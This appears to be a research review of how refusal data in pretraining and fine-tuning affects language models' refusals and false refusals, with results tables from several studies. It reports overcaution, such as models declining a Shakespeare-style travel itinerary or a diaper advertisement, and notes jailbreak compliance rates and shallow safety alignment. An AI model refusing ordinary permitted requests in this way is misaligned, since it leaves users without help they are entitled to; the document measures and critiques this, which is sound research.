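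Evidence conflicts on whether SafeLM refuses too many harmless requests. The introduction to *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest increase in false refusals, but the paper's own test on 300 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts found no increase. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., June 2026) reported that SafeLM refuses harmless requests too often. When one user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, SafeLM declined, partly because that style wasn't "culturally appropriate" for such a trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for diapers on the grounds that it couldn't promote products, especially ones for children. Both refusals then offer an alternative, as specified in the RefuseWeb instructions.

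The measured gap is smaller than these examples suggest. On 300 everyday requests, SafeLM scored 88.7 percent for helpfulness and a conventionally pretrained model scored 93.7 percent, a difference of about 15 requests. SafeLM did better in a separate comparison of answer quality, where its answers beat a set of reference answers 38 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the other model. It did much worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as "use no commas", scoring 13 percent against 27. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute that result to false refusals as well.

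None of this shows that RefuseWeb is the cause. SafeLM's pretraining also included the moral articles and the warning tags, and its instruction tuning included two public refusal datasets. The conventional model was instruction-tuned on different data, from Tülu 3, and had about a sixth as much pretraining. An apology followed by a reason and an alternative could come from RefuseWeb or from WildJailbreak. To find out which, someone would have to test SafeLM before instruction tuning or train a version without RefuseWeb.

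*Beyond Safe Data* also tested whether safety training from the pretraining stage lasts through fine-tuning. Its method adds short safety labels, rather than refusals, to the pretraining text. Each passage of up to about 100 words is followed by a label marking it safe or unsafe, and the text ends after an unsafe label. With this training, the base model's harmful compliance rate on unfinished harmful texts fell from 9.9 to 2.9 percent. But the benefit disappeared after ordinary instruction tuning on data without labels. Under one kind of attack, the model then complied with 65 percent of harmful requests, compared with 64 percent for a model that had never seen the labels. The rate was 7 percent when the fine-tuning data also had labels, and 18 percent when only the fine-tuning data had them.

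Behavior learned in pretraining may persist only if the fine-tuning data has a similar form. RefuseWeb's dialogues resemble the refusals in WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which might be why the dialogues' effect lasted, but neither team tested this.

### Chatbot refusals on the web

People have been posting ChatGPT's replies online since it came out in November 2022, and others have published chat logs and refusal datasets. Olmo 3's main web data runs from mid-2013 to late 2024, so it includes about two years of such text.

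Little in the cleaning process would remove a short refusal. The Olmo team filtered pages by address, length, language, odd symbols and internal repetition, and deleted stock phrases such as "items in cart". They also removed near-duplicate pages, and then repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" is about 40 bytes, so the search for repeated passages wouldn't find it even if it appeared on a million otherwise different pages. A page containing only a refusal would probably be too short to keep, but a forum thread or a carelessly generated article with a refusal in the middle could easily pass these filters.

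Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data contains text worded like refusals. For *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from these sources, each with a paragraph that opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". They wanted examples to compare with a model's internal states, so the number doesn't show how common refusals are in the corpus. Some of the documents may not be refusals at all, since a paragraph that opens with "I'm sorry" could come from a letter of condolence.

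A proper count would have to search a corpus for such phrases, then check a random sample of the hits to see which are refusals by a chatbot. The search is easy. Maini and colleagues used Infini-gram to look up how often harmful phrases occur per million tokens of their pretraining data, and the same lookup would work for refusal phrases. Checking the hits would take more care, because the refusal classifiers described earlier take both a request and a reply as input, and a web page often has only the reply.

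Even with a good count of the refusals, their effect would be uncertain. A few thousand refusals among trillions of tokens might have no effect, or they might be enough for the model to learn that a refusal usually follows a harmful request in text that looks like a chat.

### What base models do with harmful requests

Base models often refuse. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in chat models, which had already been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues as evidence of similar behavior in base models, which suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen behavior that base models already have.

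Their own experiment used the base version of Olmo-3-7B and the 450 prompts of XSTest. They presented each prompt as a line from a user, followed by a label for the assistant's turn, and had the model continue the text eight times. WildGuard judged the replies. Given only this format, the model refused 56.3 percent of the unsafe requests and 5.5 percent of the safe ones. XSTest's safe prompts share much of their vocabulary with its unsafe ones, so the model distinguished them fairly well for one with no assistant training. It gave harmful replies to another 27.3 percent of the unsafe requests. Most of the rest were neither refusals nor harmful, because a base model sometimes drifts off topic or writes another question.

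One of the base model's refusals, to a question about committing a massacre, began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". The model could have learned this wording from the web or from the Tülu 3 data in mid-training, where GPT-4o wrote most of the replies. The name "base model" is slightly misleading because, although nobody had fine-tuned the model, it had already trained on more than a million documents of fine-tuning data.

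The researchers then supplied the first words of the reply. When it opened with "I'm sorry", all but 7 of the model's roughly 1,600 replies to unsafe prompts were refusals. The model also refused safe requests, including one about how to stop a Python process. Both base models they tested from Alibaba's Qwen3 family reacted similarly, so the effect isn't unique to Olmo.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because WildGuard classified the supplied apology along with the rest of the reply, and a reply that opens with an apology already looks like a refusal. The model's continuation is more informative. After "I'm sorry", the model could have sympathized with someone whose program had frozen and then given the right command. It refused instead, as if the apology influenced the reply more than the request did. This fits earlier findings that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens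 of a reply.

The model can also produce the apology without an experimenter supplying it. Before the test, the researchers searched for the openings to which the model gave the highest probability. "I'm sorry" ranked sixth over 100 unsafe prompts from CoCoNot but wasn't in the top 20 over 100 ordinary requests from real chat logs, so the unsafe requests alone evidently made an apology more likely. However, the CoCoNot prompts came from that dataset's training portion, which is also in Tülu 3. If Olmo 3's mid-training kept Tülu 3's safety prompts, the model may have seen some of these requests with refusals attached, and its preference for an apology could be partly memorized.

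To connect the behavior to training data, Wang and colleagues examined the model's hidden states, which are its internal activations at a given point in the text. They collected reference states from several kinds of training documents, such as code, web pages, reasoning traces and the refusal-like documents described above. For each sampled point in a reply, they found the ten most similar reference states and recorded which kind of document each came from. When the supplied opening was "I'm sorry", a larger share of these states came from refusal-like documents than when no opening was supplied.

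Some of that similarity is built into the method, because the reference states for refusal-like text come from the phrases "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A reply that starts with one of these phrases will match at the start almost by definition. However, the researchers also sampled every eighth token after the opening and averaged over all of these points. They describe the shares as a measure of similarity, not of which documents caused the behavior.

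A different opening that leads Olmo to write out its reasoning made its refusals more selective. Refusals of unsafe requests rose to 81.9 percent, while refusals of safe ones fell slightly, to about 4 percent. In the examples shown, the model first reasons about the request and then answers or declines. The Qwen3 models did not show this benefit. In Olmo, at least, the base model can distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, but how much it uses that ability depends on how its reply begins.

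### Editing the training data and retraining

Similarity between a model's states and its training data doesn't show that the data produced the behavior. For reasoning, Wang and colleagues tested causation by changing the data. They had noticed that "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data, and that the model solves many more math problems when its reply starts with "Okay." They wanted to find out whether the data had created this link.

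They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, taken from before mid-training, on a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training mixture. One copy was trained on the original text and the other on the same text with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. The settings, random seed and order of documents were the same, so the edit must have caused any difference in the results. When replies started with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text solved 2.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The model trained on the edited text solved 37.2 percent, about as many as it solved with "Okay". Similar edits to the data of another small open model, SmolLM3, gave the same kind of result.

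Removing the old link was harder than making a new one. The model trained on the edited mixture had seen no "okay" in mid-training, and its probability of producing the word on its own fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Yet it still reasoned well when the researchers supplied the word. The link probably survived because it existed before mid-training. To break it, the researchers had to use "Okay" in place of the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer documents. After that, the model responded to "Okay" by writing a question, and accuracy dropped to 0.2 percent.

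If refusals behave in the same way, filtering them out of mid-training would make a base model less likely to start an apology, but an apology prompted by something else would still lead to a refusal. This study can't confirm that, because the researchers edited only the cues for reasoning. The claim that training data taught Olmo to follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal is an inference from the reasoning experiments and from the similarity of hidden states. It's reasonable, since it's hard to see where else the model could have learned this, but it doesn't identify which data was responsible.

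The RefuseWeb comparison comes closer to a causal test of how refusals affect models, because its models differed in whether their pretraining data contained refusals. However, it measured harmful compliance after fine-tuning and used a large, purpose-built collection, so it provides little evidence about the scattered refusals in a web crawl or a sample of Tülu 3.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because the Olmo team has released the checkpoints, the training recipe and the 10-billion-token mid-training mixture. Someone could remove any documents in the mixture that came from Tülu 3's three refusal datasets, retrain from the same checkpoint, and measure how often the new base model refuses XSTest's unsafe prompts. If it refused far less often than a copy trained on the unedited mixture, the refusal datasets would be the main source of the behavior. If the two rates were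 similar, the model probably learned to refuse from web text earlier in training or from something else in the mixture.

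## How much does adding a refusal dataset change what a model refuses?

A few hundred safety examples can make a small model refuse most harmful requests. How many harmless requests it also refuses depends heavily on what the examples contain, especially whether some show the model answering requests that only look harmful. The evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and vary its safety data, including several on fine-tuning since 2023.

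### A few hundred examples

Bianchi and colleagues built their training mixtures by adding between 100 and 2,000 of their safety records to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of LLaMA 7B on each mixture, then repeated the experiment with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B and got similar results. They scored harm with a small model they had trained to predict the 0-to-4 ratings in Anthropic's red-team data.

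When trained without any safety records, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety records and were much lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2 to 5 percent of the training mixture. General ability hardly changed. Even with 2,000 safety records, none of the three question-answering scores fell by more than 0.4 points.

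False refusals increased with the number of safety records. The model trained with 2,000 of these records treated more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest as unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data contained too few harmless requests worded like harmful ones, but they didn't test this.

### Comparing public datasets on one model

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports a much larger comparison from 2024, in which Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples from the Tulu 2 mixture, with refusals filtered out, plus one or more public safety datasets. These were the paper's own WildJailbreak, Anthropic's HH data, a preference dataset called Safe-RLHF, and DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts written by people.

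| Safety data added | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | False refusal, XSTest | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 75.9 | 49.5 |
| DAN | 53.5% | 7.6% | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Anthropic HH | 45.3% | 14.0% | 68.4 | 49.2 |
| Safe-RLHF | 77.4% | 6.4% | 72.0 | 49.3 |
| HH and Safe-RLHF | 69.2% | 7.2% | 69.3 | 48.9 |
| All three | 66.0% | 7.6% | 70.4 | 49.2 |
| WildJailbreak (200,000 records) | 3.1% | 8.8% | 74.6 | 49.7 |
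| None, but with Tulu 2's own refusals left in | 20.8% | 9.6% | 72.7 | 49.8 |

The HarmBench column covers 159 ordinary text requests. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

Adding WildJailbreak nearly eliminated harmful compliance on HarmBench and caused only one more false refusal among XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The older datasets were all much less effective at reducing harmful compliance. The HH data helped modestly but produced the most false refusals and the lowest AlpacaEval score. Safe-RLHF made the model more compliant with harmful requests. The team's explanation is that HH and Safe-RLHF are preference datasets, so supervised fine-tuning treats the preferred reply as good, even when it was only the less bad of two.

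In the last row, where the refusals in Tulu 2's general data were left in, harmful compliance was 20.8 percent, far below the rate with any of the three older safety datasets. The refusals in the general data therefore had more effect than data collected specifically for safety, at least when developers used the safety data in this way.

WildJailbreak also supplied many records, so its advantage might have come from quantity alone. To test this, the team added different amounts of WildJailbreak to half of the general mixture (about 150,000 examples).

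| WildJailbreak records | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | False refusal, XSTest | Harmful compliance, disguised requests | False refusal, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 7.2% | 72.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 8.4% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 records, just over 1 percent of the mixture. The remaining 58,000 mainly helped with jailbreaks. The disguised requests in the table come from WildJailbreak's test set, which the team built the same way as the training data, so those scores may overstate the improvement. But compliance with DAN-style jailbreaks, which came from a different source, also fell, from 33.7 percent with 2,000 records to 14.3 percent with 60,000.

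More safety data didn't produce more false refusals here, probably because half of WildJailbreak consists of harmless requests with helpful answers. When the team trained on only the harmful half, the model refused 54.4 percent of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, up from 1.6 percent with the full dataset. This supports Bianchi and colleagues' guess.

In the Tulu 2 experiment, training on only the harmful half raised false refusals on XSTest to 10 percent, whereas 2,000 safety records had pushed the earlier model past 50 percent. The share of safety data can't explain the difference, because it was probably higher in the Tulu 2 experiment. Tulu 2's larger and more varied general data may have kept false refusals lower, but the studies also used different training methods and ways of judging replies.

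The type of harmful request in the training data also mattered. A model trained only on WildJailbreak's plain requests, both harmful and harmless, complied with 1.9 percent of HarmBench's requests but 57.5 percent of disguised ones. A model trained only on the disguised requests handled that type well but complied with 20.8 percent of HarmBench's requests.

### One line of reasoning, a thousand times

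More recent experiments use reasoning models. Training a model to reason can undo much of its earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on questions from BeaverTails. Alibaba's Qwen 32B chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the questions, and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from it, gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent.

They then tried to restore refusals with 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. They built the first, DirectRefusal, by taking harmful questions and refusals from a version of BeaverTails and putting the same thought before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" The second, SafeChain, has long reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek R1.

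DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for SafeChain, but it also damaged the model's reasoning far more. Average accuracy on three science and mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent with DirectRefusal, below the original chat model's 40.8 percent, and to 56.3 percent with SafeChain.

Two other 32B reasoning models each lost about 15 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after training on DirectRefusal. Training on SafeChain lowered their scores less, but one of them gave no fewer harmful answers than before. The questions used to test for harmful answers came from BeaverTails, as did DirectRefusal's training questions, which gave DirectRefusal an advantage.

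Huang and colleagues didn't measure false refusals, but Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using the smaller s1.1-7B. They compared DirectRefusal with two datasets of about the same size whose reasoning discusses the request. The reasoning in STAR-1 cites safety policies, while the reasoning in R1-ACT states whether the request is harmful and why. They also had s1.1-7B reword each dataset, then trained the model on the reworded version.

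| Training data | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | False refusal, XSTest | Reasoning accuracy | Reasoning accuracy with reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 0% | 57.8% | n/a |
| DirectRefusal | 1.2% | 50.2% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 17.1% | 50.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 40.0% | 18.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

The model refused none of XSTest's safe prompts before safety training, and half of them after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1. Training on R1-ACT led to fewer of these refusals, perhaps because 100 of its 959 examples are harmless requests with helpful answers. The R1-ACT model's 40 percent rate of harmful answers is hard to interpret because the same model gave safe answers 98.4 percent of the time on three other safety tests with a different judge.

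Training on only ten examples from DirectRefusal raised average safety on those three tests from 38.3 to 89.3 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the full dataset. False refusals were already at 48.2 percent. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. That would explain why so few examples are needed, but ten examples evidently don't teach the model which requests it shouldn't refuse.

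They attribute the loss of reasoning ability to training on text unlike what the model would write itself. In support of this, rewording DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy and lowered average safety by only about three points. But rewording also turned one fixed line into many different ones, so the added variety could explain part of the recovery. Rewording STAR-1, which was already varied, recovered only 3.4 points.

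*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short or template-based reasoning in safety data worked about as well for safety as long reasoning did, so short reasoning isn't necessarily the problem. But even the short reasoning in that paper includes an analysis of the request and a check against a policy, which DirectRefusal's single line doesn't.

Estimates of how much accuracy a model loses also vary a lot between studies. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B solved 48.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems in Huang and colleagues' test and 74.4 percent in Xie and colleagues' test. Both studies found a serious loss, but its size is uncertain.

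### Replacing the replies to harmless requests

The source of the replies may also affect false refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They produced the refusals by instructing Qwen3-8B itself to refuse each harmful request, then keeping the replies that WildGuard classified as refusals.

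One version retried the requests that the model had failed to refuse. Training on this version's refusals alone reduced unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.3 to 0.1 percent, even though the training requests were all about politics. But the model also refused 74 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2 percent, so much of the improvement probably came from refusing almost anything that looked sensitive.

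To counteract this, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain with helpful answers. On these examples, training penalized the model for moving away from its original predictions on that text, rather than teaching it to imitate the answers as usual. One version of the data kept SafeChain's answers, while the other used nearly all the same prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B generated and WildGuard classified as non-refusals.

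The model refused 15.2 percent of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on SafeChain's answers and 5.2 percent when trained on its own. In a second comparison using a different set of refusals, the rate fell from 25.2 to 4.4 percent. Training on its own answers modestly increased how often the model responded unsafely.

A ten-point difference would not be very convincing by itself, because repeating a training run with another random seed changed the XSTest rate by as much as eight points, but the second comparison makes the effect more believable. Its cause is less clear, because the replacement changed both who wrote the answers and whether anyone had checked them. The improvement could have come from removing bad answers rather than from using the model's own words.

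Adding harmless data can also weaken refusals that developers want to keep. After twelve passes through one mixture with SafeChain's answers, the model gave unsafe answers to 18.5 percent of the general harmful requests, not far below the untrained model's 26.3 percent. López-Ávila and colleagues got a better result with more targeted data. They wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful political requests, on the same topic but with a different intent. Adding these reduced false refusals on similar held-out prompts from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, while refusals of the harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 percent.

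### Training on FalseReject

The *FalseReject* dataset contains only harmless prompts that sound alarming. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models write about 16,000 of them and kept those that at least one model in a test group refused. Each response points out that the request could have a safe or an unsafe meaning, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the other, and ends with a word of caution.

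Base models were fine-tuned on 12,000 general examples, with or without another 1,300 from FalseReject. The general examples came from either Tülu 3 or OpenThoughts, a reasoning dataset. The following are the shares of Llama-3 8B's answers that were acceptable.

| Training data | Harmless prompts, FalseReject test | Harmless prompts, OR-Bench | Harmful prompts, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 57.4% | 44.6% | 99.4% |
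| Tülu 3 and FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 99.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 97.3% | 98.3% | 38.3% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding FalseReject to Tülu 3 greatly reduced false refusals without reducing safety. The improvement on OR-Bench was 20 points, about half that on FalseReject's own test, and the model still refused roughly a third of OR-Bench prompts. OR-Bench gives the better estimate because its prompts come from a different source than FalseReject's. Accuracy on grade-school math was unchanged.

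The model trained only on OpenThoughts reasoning data answered most harmful requests. Surprisingly, adding 1,300 FalseReject answers to harmless prompts made it safe. This is probably because those answers describe what the model won't help with, so training on them also makes it more cautious.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates this success because it accepts answers that help with the safe part of a request and avoid the rest, whether the prompt is harmless or harmful. A model that answered every request this way would score 100 percent in every column, and FalseReject trains models to answer this way. The scores therefore show that outright refusals of harmless prompts became rarer, but they do not measure how often users got a complete answer.

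### Weighing harmful answers against false refusals

Percentages on two tests can't be compared directly, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found 7,873 harmful jailbreak prompts in a collection of one million real chatbot conversations, about 0.8 percent. The true share of harmful requests was probably higher, because the search kept a prompt only if it came from a single-turn conversation flagged by a moderation tool and if it made a lightly safety-trained model misbehave.

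Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 1 percent are harmful and another 2 percent (an assumed figure) are harmless but sound alarming. Suppose also that the test results for Qwen3-8B, before and after training on political refusals alone, hold for these two groups.

- Harmful answers fall from about 263 to 1, so the training prevents about 261.
- False refusals rise from 40 to 1,480, so it adds 1,440.

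The model refuses about 5.5 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it avoids. In general, if $h$ is the share of harmful requests, $b$ the share of alarming but harmless ones, $\Delta c$ the fall in harmful compliance and $\Delta f$ the rise in false refusals, this ratio is

$$\frac{b\,\Delta f}{h\,\Delta c} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.72}{0.01 \times 0.2612} \approx 5.5$$

The ratio of added false refusals to prevented harmful answers depends strongly on who uses the model. It would be 55 if only 0.1 percent of requests were harmful, and about 0.55 if 10 percent were. The calculation also assumes that the training does not affect ordinary requests. If the model started refusing even 1 percent of the remaining 97,000, that would add 970 more false refusals.

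Whether 5.5 unnecessary refusals per harmful answer prevented is acceptable depends on the harm. Most people would accept 1,440 unnecessary refusals to prevent 261 sets of working instructions for a weapon, but not to prevent 261 rude jokes. The safety tests count a set of weapon instructions and a rude joke equally, as one harmful answer each.

Better data can avoid most of this trade-off. López-Ávila and colleagues cite published results for ThinkSafe, a similar method used to train the same model on a broad range of harmful requests. The trained model gave unsafe answers 5.6 percent of the time on average across the three general tests, and it refused 1.2 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. At the rates assumed above, this training would prevent about 207 harmful answers and reduce false refusals from 40 to 24. The two studies may not have used exactly the same test prompts, but the difference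 in their results is too large for that to matter much.

### What carries over to larger models

All of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most used 7 or 8 billion. They show that the choice of safety data can cause large changes in what a model refuses, because little else differed between the models being compared. They are weaker evidence of how large the changes would be in a bigger model. WildJailbreak had nearly the same effect on a 13B model as on the 7B one, which is some evidence that the effect holds at larger sizes, but the increase in size was small. Bianchi and colleagues noted that they didn't know whether larger models would need the same number of examples.

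The same refusal training can affect even similarly sized models differently. López-Ávila and colleagues applied one training recipe to Qwen3-8B and to a 7B model derived from DeepSeek R1. Afterward, Qwen3-8B refused 83 percent of harmful political requests, while the 7B model refused 56 percent.

Adding the FalseReject dataset to OpenThoughts raised the StrongREJECT score by 62 points, but adding it to Tülu 3, which already contains thousands of refusals, raised the score by less than one point. Developers of large models combine many sources of safety data, so their mixtures are probably more like Tülu 3 in this respect. One more public dataset might therefore hardly change how often their models refuse harmful requests. It could still change how the models treat harmless ones, as FalseReject did with Tülu 3.

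The experiments also stop after supervised fine-tuning, but most large models then go through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which could correct false refusals that a dataset introduced or add new ones. We therefore can't tell how much of a large model's refusal behavior came from WildJailbreak just from knowing that it was trained on that dataset.

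## What does the model learn from the wording of the refusals?

The model mostly learns how to open a refusal. When many records begin with the same refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", the model quickly learns that opening, along with a rough idea of which requests call for it. Researchers have tested this by changing only the replies to a fixed set of harmful requests. Deleting the refusal statement and keeping the explanation roughly halved false refusals and hardly affected compliance with harmful requests.

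### Why a repeated opening is easy to learn

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 refusals. Each starts with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" (about ten tokens) and continues with a 60-token rationale written for that request. In one pass through the data, the model trains on the opening 1,000 times and on each rationale once. Rationales overlap, so if 300 of them mention that something is illegal, the model trains on that idea 300 times per pass. But no complete rationale is repeated nearly as often as the opening.

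These counts overstate how much more the model learns from the opening, because repetition has diminishing returns. Supervised fine-tuning raises the model's score for each recorded token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.99 when $p$ is 1 percent and 0.01 when $p$ is 99 percent. The model therefore learns the words of the opening early, and most of the 1,000 repetitions teach it little more about them.

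What remains is learning *when* to use the opening. Say the training mixture also contains 4,000 ordinary records, none of which starts with an apology. A model that ignored the request could do no better than give the apology a probability of 20 percent every time, and its average loss on this choice would be

$$-0.2 \log 0.2 - 0.8 \log 0.8 \approx 0.50$$

If refusals all open with the same stock phrase and ordinary requests rarely contain alarming words, a model can bring its loss on that phrase close to zero by learning a list of alarming words. A reply that starts "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is harder to predict from such a list, because the model has to work out what the request is about to get even the first word right.

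### Safety training and the first few tokens

Older evidence suggests that safety training acts mainly on the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared how a chat model and its base model predicted each token of harmful answers to harmful requests. Their predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Training had made the chat model unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop it from continuing one.

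They trace this to gaps in the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying and then change course. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to correct.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds the explanation that the base model can already continue a refusal once someone has started it. The paper proves that if the base model gives the right next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Late tokens in a refusal are predictable, so training on them should change the model less than training on early ones.

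However, the proof needs probabilities close to 1, and those measured in two Llama base models level off at around 0.5. At that value $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction. The probabilities do rise sharply after the first few tokens, which supports a weaker version of the argument. Repetition probably explains some of the rest of the effect, since the shared opening pushes the model in the same direction in every record, while the rationales push it in many different directions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the effect to a training signal that weakens at later positions.

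The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against concluding that safety training changes only a model's style, since the evidence comes from selected models and settings. How much the changes from training are concentrated at the start of replies also depends on how the replies are written. For *ShallowDefend* (2026), researchers trained a model to assess the request in writing before deciding whether to answer. The changes then spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards.

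### Separating the refusal statement from the rationale

If models learn mainly from the opening, changing the opening should change what they refuse. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal*, using the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data. A search for stock phrases showed that 1,922 of the 2,163 responses in the full dataset (89 percent) open with a refusal and then explain it.

They sampled 256 safety records and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct put every response into the same form, with one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. From these they made several versions of the dataset:

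- The *component* versions keep only the statement, only the rationale, or both.
- The *position* versions put the statement at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.
- The *explicitness* versions have no statement. One names the requested action in the rationale ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), and the other replaces it with a phrase such as "this kind of behavior".

They mixed each version with the same 1,024 general records from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture for ten passes. The requests and training settings never changed, so any consistent difference must come from the replies. The table shows the component results. Harmful compliance is the average over HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench.

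| Model | False refusal, XSTest: both parts | Statement only | Rationale only | Harmful compliance: both parts | Statement only | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 52% | 29% | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 51% | 44% | 25% | 16% | 27% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 50% | 32% | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 69% | 35% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

Every model falsely refused far less often when trained on rationales alone than when trained on both parts of the refusal, and its rate of harmful compliance changed by no more than one percentage point. On MaliciousInstruct, a simpler test, compliance rose from 0 to 6 percent in Mistral and from 2 to 6 percent in Llama. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead, the rise disappeared in Mistral and shrank to two percentage points in Llama.

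Moving the same statement from the beginning to the end also reduced false refusals in all four models, from 61 to 40 percent for Llama. Rationales that named the requested action led to the lowest false refusal rates, 17 to 28 percent, compared with 31 to 40 percent for vague rationales. Harmful compliance was slightly higher with the specific rationales, at up to 8 percent on MaliciousInstruct.

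Length doesn't explain the difference in false refusals. Rationales cut to their first sentence average 98 characters, close to the 89 of a bare refusal statement, and Llama trained on them falsely refused 26 percent of the time. The effect also persists in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B refused half of the safe prompts when trained on refusal statements with rationales, and 25 percent when trained on rationales alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates were 58 and 21 percent.

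Adding safety records raised Llama's false refusal rate most when the records contained only statements. As the number of records grew from 256 to 2,048, the rate rose from 52 to 84 percent with statements alone, from 61 to 65 percent with both statements and rationales, and from 29 to 30 percent with rationales alone. In the other three models, the rate with rationales alone rose by 7 to 11 points, so the amount of data can still matter when the statement is left out.

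The scoring probably makes the gap look larger than it would seem to users. Kim and Kim counted a reply as a false refusal if it contained any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then answered the question. One such reply apologizes that a language model can't kick a ball, then gives tips on shooting a goal. A model trained to open with an apology will produce more replies like that. GPT-5.1 used the same rules, so its agreement doesn't show how much of the gap comes from apologies attached to useful answers. But some of the refusals are real. After training on both parts, one model declined to explain how to fix a cracked pipe and suggested calling a plumber.

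### Does the refusal statement make models rely on surface cues?

Kim and Kim argue that refusal statements cause false refusals by making models rely on surface cues. The evidence for this varies in quality.

The first measurement is the entropy of the model's first token, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. On harmful prompts, Llama's entropy was 0.04 after training with both parts and 1.11 with rationales alone, roughly equivalent to one likely first word versus three. But a fixed opening would produce this result even in a model that interpreted every request correctly, so the result is weak evidence about surface cues.

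The second, more relevant measurement was how much the entropy changed when the prompt's tokens were blanked out one at a time. The results for 79 safe XSTest prompts were then sorted by hand. In Llama trained with both parts, 61 percent of the prompts fell into the "risky" group, where the model was sensitive mainly to an alarming word, and only 9 percent into the "meaningful" group. With rationales alone, 99 percent were meaningful. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the opening token largely determines whether the first model refuses, while in the second it may just begin a sentence about the topic and so depend on the words that name the topic.

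Two further experiments changed the wording of the opening.

| Model | Apology, fixed wording | Apology, 15 wordings | "Thank you for asking!" | No fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 45% | 56% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 51% | 37% | 45% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 56% | 49% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 57% | 46% | 35% |

*False refusals on XSTest. All four versions include the same rationales.*

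Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale brought back most of Llama's false refusals, even though the phrase contains no refusal. This is probably because the phrase, like an apology, appeared only in the safety records, so the model could learn to produce it whenever a request resembled them. Adding the phrase to the Alpaca records too would test this explanation, because it would no longer distinguish the two sets of records.

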